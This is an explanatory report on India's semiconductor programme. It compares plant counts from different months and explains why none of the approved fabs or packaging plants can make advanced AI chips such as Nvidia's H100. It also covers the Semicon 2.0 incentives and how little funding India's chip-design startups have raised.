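Counts of India's plants differ mainly because they come from different months and some include projects that are only planned. In September 2025 PIB's *India's Chip Revolution* (2025), a government factsheet, listed ten approved projects. In April 2026 Takshashila Institution described eight packaging plants and one commercial silicon fab as still under construction. That July, Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented the CG Semi plant as proof of momentum, according to Business Today's *CG Semi plant is further proof* (2026).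 On 17 September Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026) reported 12 approved plants, five of them in commercial production.

None of the 12 can make an advanced AI chip. The Dholera fab is the most capable silicon plant among them, with processes from 110 nanometres down to 28. According to Outlook Business, it will start with 90-nanometre chips of the kind used in cars and industrial equipment. TSMC makes the H100 on a 4-nanometre-class process, which is several generations more advanced.

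Nvidia's largest 28-nanometre GPU, from 2015, fitted 8 billion transistors into 601 square millimetres, while the H100 has 80 billion. At the older density, the H100's transistors would cover about 6,000 square millimetres, seven times the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Such a chip would also be slow and use an enormous amount of power.

Packaging does not solve this problem. An AI chip needs its processor and high-bandwidth memory side by side on a very finely wired base, but Micron's plant at Sanand packages ordinary memory by standard methods. The American company 3D Glass Solutions plans more advanced packaging in Odisha, in eastern India, but a foreign fab would still have to supply the processors. The official factsheet mentions 2-nanometre technology in reference to a design office that Arm, a British chip-design company, opened in Bengaluru, and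 no Indian fab plans to produce chips at that level.

In 2026 the cabinet approved a second phase, Semicon 2.0, with ₹1.28 lakh crore (₹1.28 trillion) in new incentives, about two-thirds more than the first. It emphasises equipment, materials, design companies and skilled workers, according to Hindustan Times' *Beyond the fabs* (2026). These are sensible targets, since Sudevan (2026), in *India's semiconductor sector needs a robust ancillary ecosystem*, found in November that Indian plants still import specialty chemicals, gases, equipment and even spare parts.

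Design is the part of the programme closest to AI chips, but its startups have raised little money. Vaishnaw told IANS (*Foundation of semiconductor industry laid in India*, 2026) that more than 105 startups had joined the first phase and that about 20 of them had raised about ₹800 crore from investors. That averages ₹40 crore each, or about $4.5 million, while designing a leading-edge processor can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. India hopes to have its own GPU by 2029, but to get one that competes with Nvidia's, it will almost certainly have to use a foreign foundry, most likely TSMC.
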